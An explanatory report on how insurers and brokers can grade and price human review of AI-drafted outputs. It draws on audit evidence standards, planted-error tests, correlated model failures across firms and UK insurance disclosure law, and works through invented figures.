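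The lesson transfers only partly to human review. An attacker looks for an unprotected account, so one gap can defeat the control. A language model's errors are not aimed at the letters nobody reads, so handlers who check half the letters properly still protect the customers who receive that half. But a fraudster who learns that the home insurer reviews only payments above £10,000 can claim £9,900 to avoid review, and partial review then has the same weakness as partial authentication.

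Travelers v. International Control Services shows how an insurer may respond when it believes a company's answer was wrong. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had told the insurer Travelers that it required multi-factor authentication for administrator access. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers investigated and alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall. Travelers asked a federal court to void the policy from the start. The two companies soon agreed to do so, so the court did not decide how much authentication would have made the answer true.

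A similar dispute over human review would probably be harder to settle, because an investigator can find out whether a server required a code but perhaps not whether a handler opened the policy. If the home insurer told its liability insurer that "a person reviews every letter", the two could also disagree about whether ninety seconds counts as a review. Law360 advises applicants to agree definitions with the insurer and to date their answers, because an accurate answer about AI can soon go out of date.

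Under some state laws and policy terms, a misstatement counts against the policyholder only if it was material to the risk or contributed to it, according to Haynes Boone's *5 issues for policyholders pursuing recovery litigation to consider*. If the home insurer's handlers skipped some letters but did read the burst pipe letter and missed the endorsement, the insurer could argue that its misstatement was unrelated to the claim.

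No broker or insurer discussed here has published an equivalent of the Marsh McLennan study for human review of AI. Some may have private data, but probably not much. Lior and Madhok report that there is little historical loss data on AI incidents of any kind, so underwriters rely on scenarios and comparisons with older risks. Even a large insurer would struggle to relate review to claims if its application form had never asked about review.

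The nearest figure comes from Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who analysed reported incidents collected by the OECD. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes his study. The rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. But the unsupervised systems may include vehicles and robots, which can hurt people in ways that a drafting tool can't. The data also can't show how often supervised systems ran without incident. Eling calls the patterns descriptive and warns against treating the growth in reported incidents as an estimate of losses.

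Some insurers are building internal databases of AI lawsuits and near misses, according to the WTW article. The databases could eventually show whether firms with human review have fewer or smaller claims, if the insurers also record who reviewed each output, what that person could see and how long the review took.

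## How an underwriter or broker can grade human review

Until insurers have enough claims data to relate human review to losses, an underwriter has to judge each firm's review from whatever evidence the firm can produce. Auditors of American public companies face a similar problem when they decide whether a company's controls over its accounts work, because many of those controls consist of a manager looking at figures and approving them.

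### What auditors accept as evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for these auditors. Under its current standard on internal controls, *AS 2201*, an auditor tests both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. The second test includes checking whether the people who carry out the control have the necessary authority and competence.

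The home insurer's letter review could fail either test. Suppose the procedure gives handlers fifteen minutes per letter and access to the whole policy, but a backlog has cut the time to ninety seconds. The design is sound, but the control isn't operating as designed. If the review screen leaves out endorsements, the design is at fault, and handlers who follow the procedure will still approve the wrong refusal.

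In a management review control, a manager typically compares recorded figures with the figures she expected and investigates large differences. PCAOB inspectors often found that auditors had tested such controls badly. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by the 2010 inspections, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the company's controls, for reasons that included poor testing of these reviews. The PCAOB staff's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013) warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. The auditor also has to judge how precise the review was, meaning whether it could have found an error large enough to matter.

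Several of the staff's criteria for precision apply to claims letters. Checking single items is usually more precise than checking totals, so a handler who reads each letter could find a missed endorsement that wouldn't show up in a monthly chart of refusals. A check aimed directly at the risk is more precise than an indirect one, such as proofreading a refusal for tone. The threshold for investigating also matters, because a handler who looks into a draft only when it differs from the customer's claim by more than £1,000 will miss a £900 mistake.

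In the staff's example, a company has four branches. Each month, every branch's financial controller compares the branch's expenses with last year's and with the forecast, then discusses any large differences with the chief financial officer. An auditor who only collected signatures would learn only that the meetings took place. The staff suggest that she also repeat the comparison for selected months and check whether she finds the same differences.

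AS 2201 ranks tests of controls by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. Asking alone is not enough to show that a control is effective, but most insurance application forms contain only questions. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works.

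An underwriter can't copy everything an auditor does. An auditor has access to the company's records and gives an opinion on whether its controls are effective. An underwriter may have only a form and a few days, and she needs a number she can use to set a price.

### A scale of evidence

The scale in this table adapts the audit rules to human review of AI output. It is a new proposal, not an industry standard. A premium credit is a discount for something that lowers the risk.

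| Grade | What the firm can show | What it justifies | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A policy document that requires review | Asking for more evidence | Any premium credit |
| 2 | Records of reviewers' workload, access and authority | Treating the review as workable | Assuming that reviewers carry it out |
| 3 | Logs from several months of ordinary work | Believing that reviewers follow the procedure | Assuming that they find errors |
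| 4 | Results for planted errors and for correct outputs | A cautious credit for the kinds of error tested | A credit for other errors, or after a change of model |
| 5 | Independent tests, repeated over time | A larger credit, if the results are good | Assuming that reviewers would catch a new kind of fault |

A high grade means the evidence is good, but that evidence can show that the review is bad. If independent testers find every quarter that a firm's handlers catch 20% of errors, the firm has grade 5 evidence of a weak control, so the underwriter has to record the result next to the grade. She should also avoid charging this firm more than a competitor that has never tested its reviewers, or firms will learn not to test. It would be better to assume that an untested review achieves little until the firm shows otherwise.

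That assumption is unfair to firms whose reviewers are good but untested. They can start to correct it with a test of 20 planted errors, which costs £1,150 at the costs assumed earlier for the claims department. A small law firm without a compliance department could have one partner build the test and another take it.

An underwriter can often find a problem at grade 2 with simple arithmetic. A firm that issues 50,000 letters a year and allows fifteen minutes for each needs 12,500 hours of review, or about eight full-time handlers. If it has only three handlers, each letter gets less than six minutes even if they do nothing else.

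At grade 3, useful logs record what the reviewer opened as well as what she approved. PCAOB staff warn auditors to test the reports that a reviewer relies on, because even a careful reviewer can miss an error when the data is incomplete. An underwriter could ask for the same kind of test, such as comparing the review screen with ten complete policies.

The value of grade 4 evidence depends heavily on which errors the firm planted. Once a premium depends on the result, the firm has a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch. The underwriter should ask to see the planted errors, or supply some herself, based on claims she has paid. The grade applies only to the task tested, so a firm might have grade 4 evidence for refusal letters and grade 1 for its chatbot.

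For grade 5, the testers have to be independent as well as competent. AS 2201 bars auditors from using the work of people with low objectivity, however competent those people are. A team leader whose bonus depends on the catch rate shouldn't run the test, but an internal auditor who reports to somebody else probably could. Auditors also have to vary their tests from year to year so staff can't predict them.

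When auditors test a control partway through the year, they need further evidence for the remaining months, especially if something has changed. An underwriter could likewise ask for a new test of human review if the firm has changed its model since the last test.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm issues 50,000 AI-drafted outputs a year, 2% of them are wrong before review, and its reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors. These figures and the costs that follow are invented.

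The reviewers caught 70% of the planted errors, but 20 errors are too few to fix the true rate. One way to estimate it is to start by treating every catch rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After 14 catches and six misses, the estimate becomes:

(14 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 68%

On the same assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 48% and 85%. The next table shows what that range means for claims if one wrong output in 50 leads to a claim, the average claim costs £20,000, and reviewers never make a correct output wrong.

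| Catch rate | Wrong outputs sent | Expected claims | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 20 | £400,000 |
| 48% | 520 | 10.4 | £208,000 |
| 68% | 320 | 6.4 | £128,000 |
| 85% | 150 | 3 | £60,000 |

If the test were representative, £128,000 would be the right figure for pricing. An insurer that covers many such firms would overestimate the cost at some and underestimate it at others, and the mistakes would roughly cancel out. But firms with poor results are less likely to show them to an underwriter, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Both are reasons to price closer to £208,000.

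The credit should depend on how much better this firm's review is than the average firm's, not on the full 68% of AI error costs that review appears to save its insurer. The ordinary premium probably reflects some checking already, because the insurer set it using past claims from firms that also had people checking their work.

No published figure exists for the average firm's catch rate, so this example uses 60%. At that rate, the average firm's expected cost would be £160,000, and this firm's £128,000 is 20% lower. If AI errors account for a quarter of expected claims under the policy, a 20% saving on them justifies about 5% off the whole premium. But there is about a one-in-five chance that the firm's true catch rate is below 60%. If it were 48%, the firm's AI errors would cost 30% more than the average firm's. A cautious underwriter might therefore offer a 2% discount or ask for a larger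 test.

If the reviewers caught 140 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%, and the underwriter could be confident that the firm was better than this assumed average. The extra 180 planted errors would cost about £10,350, compared with a saving in expected claims of about £32,000 a year.

False corrections could eliminate the credit. If reviewers spoiled 1% of the firm's 49,000 outputs that were correct before review, they would create 490 new errors. The number of wrong outputs would then fall only from 1,000 to 810 with a catch rate of 68%, and would rise to 1,010 with a catch rate of 48%. A test that uses only planted errors therefore can't support a credit, because it doesn't measure false corrections. To be 95% confident that reviewers spoil less than 1% of correct outputs, the firm would have to test them on about 300 such outputs and find no false corrections.

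The 2% error prevalence is uncertain too. If it comes from ten faulty drafts in a random sample of 500, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 4%, so the expected cost could be half the estimate or almost double it. The percentage credit would hardly change, provided that reviewers spoil few correct outputs, because the costs with and without review would change in the same proportion.

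A record without claims is weak evidence that a firm's review works. Auditors aren't allowed to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts, and underwriters have similar reasons to be careful. A firm a tenth of this size would have no claims in about half of all years with this review, and in about one year in seven with no review. A clean record may also mean only that customers haven't noticed the errors yet, since Allianz's *AI Risk* describes AI losses as lagging behind adoption.

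### When one model fault reaches many firms

An insurer can cope with a bad year at one firm because most of the other firms it covers are having ordinary ones. It loses that protection when losses from one cause build up at many insured firms, which is called accumulation.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports on a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that describes two ways AI systems can fail together. One is concentration, where many firms depend on the same supplier or model, so one failure affects them all. The other is correlation, where systems from different suppliers fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. Firms that have deliberately bought from different suppliers may therefore be less diversified than they think. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of more than 350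 language models, in which accurate models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes.

The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so its evidence is expert opinion rather than loss data. Its example of shared dependence, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not directly involve AI.

The effect on an insurer can be large even when the correlation is small. If n similar firms each have losses with a standard deviation of σ, and the losses of any two firms have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss per firm is:

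σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If an insurer covers 100 firms whose losses each have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the average loss per firm is 10% of σ when the losses are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two firms' losses, it is 33% of σ, and insuring 10,000 firms instead of 100 lowers it only to 32%.

Human review reduces accumulation only if reviewers catch the shared fault. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms like the one in the worked example, all using the same model. An update makes the model overlook endorsements, and for one month an extra 5% of outputs are wrong, or about 210 at each firm. The extra claims cost the insurer about £2.7 million if reviewers catch 68% of these errors, and about £7.6 million if they catch only 10%.

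The insurer cannot use a catch rate measured before the update to predict which of these will happen. Reviewers at different firms often have similar training, screens and time limits, so a fault that gets past one team may get past most of them.

Even weak review could give early warning. With a catch rate of 10%, reviewers at each firm would correct about 21 of these errors in the month. They might think little of it, but 100 firms would make 2,100 corrections of the same kind. If firms reported unusual corrections to the insurer or the software supplier, either could spot the pattern within days. Stopping the model after a week would prevent roughly three quarters of the loss. For early warning, prompt reporting could be more useful than a higher catch rate. Being able to manage without the model for a while also helps, and Zurich recommends that organisations test whether they can switch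 to alternatives.

Nobody knows how large such an event could be. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS. The broker Aon has warned of systemic losses from failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Lockton Re and Armilla share this concern, and Asia Insurance Review quotes them as saying that AI can create correlation across portfolios that look diverse. All of these companies earn money from insurance, but the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on their estimates.

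An underwriter should therefore apply any credit for review only to the part of the premium that covers ordinary errors. For AI risks, Martin Eling recommends narrow cover, conservative limits and scenario-based pricing, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

### Conditions, limits and monitoring

An underwriter who doubts a firm's review can protect the insurer through the policy's terms, most directly with a condition that the firm must review certain outputs.

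In the UK, the effect of breaking such a condition depends partly on its type. The insurer can decline the claim if it is a "condition precedent", but for a mere condition it can only claim damages from the firm, which are rarely worth much. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* adds that the label in the policy does not always decide the matter.

Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* also prevents an insurer from relying on a breach if the firm shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred. Suppose the firm's liability policy requires handlers to open the customer's policy before they approve a refusal, and the handler of the burst pipe claim didn't. The liability insurer could probably rely on the breach, because she might have found the endorsement if she had opened the policy. The firm couldn't avoid this by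 showing that its handlers miss a third of errors anyway, because reading the policy would still have improved the customer's chances. If the handler had followed the condition for this letter and broken it only for others, the insurer would normally have to pay.

Section 11 doesn't cover terms that define the risk as a whole. An insurer might therefore write the policy to cover only "reviewed outputs" and argue that review is part of how the risk is defined. Businesses can also agree to terms less favourable than the Act's, if the insurer meets the Act's requirements for making those terms clear.

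If a policy condition requires "adequate human oversight", the insurer and the firm may disagree about what is adequate. A minimum catch rate is clearer, but a firm can miss it through bad luck. If the policy required reviewers to catch at least 14 out of 20 errors, reviewers with a true catch rate of 75% would fail about one test in five. The underwriter could instead require the firm to run the test every quarter and report the result, both of which the firm can control.

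A sublimit caps what the policy pays for one kind of loss. A sublimit of £150,000 a year for AI errors would cover the worked example's expected cost of £128,000, but not all of the £208,000 expected at a catch rate of 48%. Across 100 such firms, the insurer could never pay more than £15 million a year for AI errors, however badly the model failed and however many errors the reviewers missed. A sublimit therefore protects the insurer against accumulation better than any term about review. The drawback is that the firm has no cover above the sublimit in a year of heavy losses, when it most needs insurance.

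A retention is the part of each claim that the firm pays. If the firm pays the first £5,000 of each claim, the worked example's 6.4 claims would cost it £32,000 a year, so it would gain from catching more errors. But it might settle small claims without telling the insurer, who would then miss the earliest signs that a model had started to fail.

Continuous monitoring would let an insurer follow the review during the year instead of asking about it at renewal. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in an article on Mondaq, suggests that monitoring data could partly make up for the lack of AI claims history. The insurer might receive error rates, logs, records of model updates and override rates. Browne Jacobson expects that firms without monitoring may face higher retentions, lower sublimits or refusal of cover, as firms without multi-factor authentication have in cyber insurance. PYMNTS's *Is the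 Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that cover for AI agents may come to depend on when a person must approve an action and what records the firm keeps.

However, an insurer that receives override rates every day has only grade 3 evidence. It would learn more from ten planted errors a month. Those would cost about £6,900 a year at the earlier rates, excluding software. That may be more than a small firm could save on its premium.

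Monitoring also raises privacy problems. Claims files contain details of customers' health and finances, and a law firm that shared its drafts might breach client confidentiality. The insurer can avoid much of this by accepting counts, such as 14 out of 20, instead of documents.

Coverage disputes may be harder to avoid. Browne Jacobson warns that gaps in the logs, slow responses to alerts and problems already visible in the data could all give an insurer grounds to contest a claim. But under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a firm does not have to volunteer what the insurer already knows, or information that the insurer holds and its underwriter can readily get. An insurer that had received data showing falling catch rates for six months would struggle to argue at renewal that the firm had hidden them.

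### What the broker has to get right

Under the Act, a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys insurance in the UK. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it should ask more. The disclosure must be reasonably clear and accessible, and every material statement of fact must be substantially correct. A circumstance is material if it would influence whether a prudent insurer takes the risk, or on what terms.

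"All outputs are reviewed" is risky to put in such a presentation. It is false if one routine letter skips review, and it may mislead even if true, because it leaves out that handlers have ninety seconds. International Control Services allegedly made a similarly broad claim to Travelers about multi-factor authentication. The company lost its policy, worth $1 million (Reed Smith, 2022), seven weeks after Travelers sued, according to the dates in Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*.

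That was an American case, and the UK's remedies are more proportionate unless the firm acted deliberately or recklessly. An insurer that would have charged more if it had known the truth can reduce its payments in the same proportion. For example, if it gave a 5% credit because of the statement about review, it could pay 95% of a claim. If it would have refused to insure the firm, it could avoid the policy but would have to return the premium. A firm that didn't care whether its presentation was fair counts as reckless, and the insurer could then refuse every claim and keep the premium.

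A broker can help the client write something narrower. For example:

> Handlers approve every refusal letter before we send it. Letters offering full payment of less than £500 go out without review. In October, handlers had about six minutes per letter and could open the full policy. In a test that month, they corrected 14 of 20 planted errors and introduced no errors into 300 correct letters. Our supplier updated the model on 3 November, and we have not repeated the test.

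This statement may earn a smaller credit than "all outputs are reviewed", but it is much easier to defend after a loss. The client can correct it until the contract begins, so the broker should ask again shortly before then whether anything has changed.

The broker also has to find out who knows what. The law treats the firm as knowing whatever its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, including those at the broker. If a claims manager mentions the ninety seconds to the broker, even informally, the firm may have to disclose it. The firm must also make a reasonable search of the information available to it, which in practice means asking the claims department as well as reading the policy document.

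The duty could discourage testing. A firm that has measured a poor catch rate will probably have to disclose it, while one that has never tested has no result to disclose. It isn't clear that a search of available information includes running a new test. But the Act partly closes this gap by treating a person as knowing something if she suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who cancels a test because she suspects that handlers approve letters unread is in a weaker position than one who never thought about it.

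Finally, the broker has to compare policy wordings each year, because a renewed professional liability policy could contain a new AI exclusion. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved away from policies that don't mention AI, towards either explicit "affirmative warranties" or absolute exclusions. In cyber insurance, by contrast, Cueto notes that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI.

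Besides looking for exclusions, the broker should check whether cover depends on human review and how the policy defines it, whether legal costs count towards the sublimit, and whether the firm must report a change of model. The firm's contract with its software supplier also matters because, as Rosanes points out, after a loss the firm may blame the developer and the developer may blame the way the firm set up the system.

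A cheaper policy can be worse value. Suppose one insurer offers £32,000 off the premium if the firm accepts a condition that a competent person reviews every output, and another charges the full price without the condition. If a breach could leave the firm without cover for a £500,000 claim, the discount is worth taking only if the condition adds less than a 6.4% chance a year of that happening. The claims manager can estimate that chance better than the broker because they know how often letters go out unreviewed.
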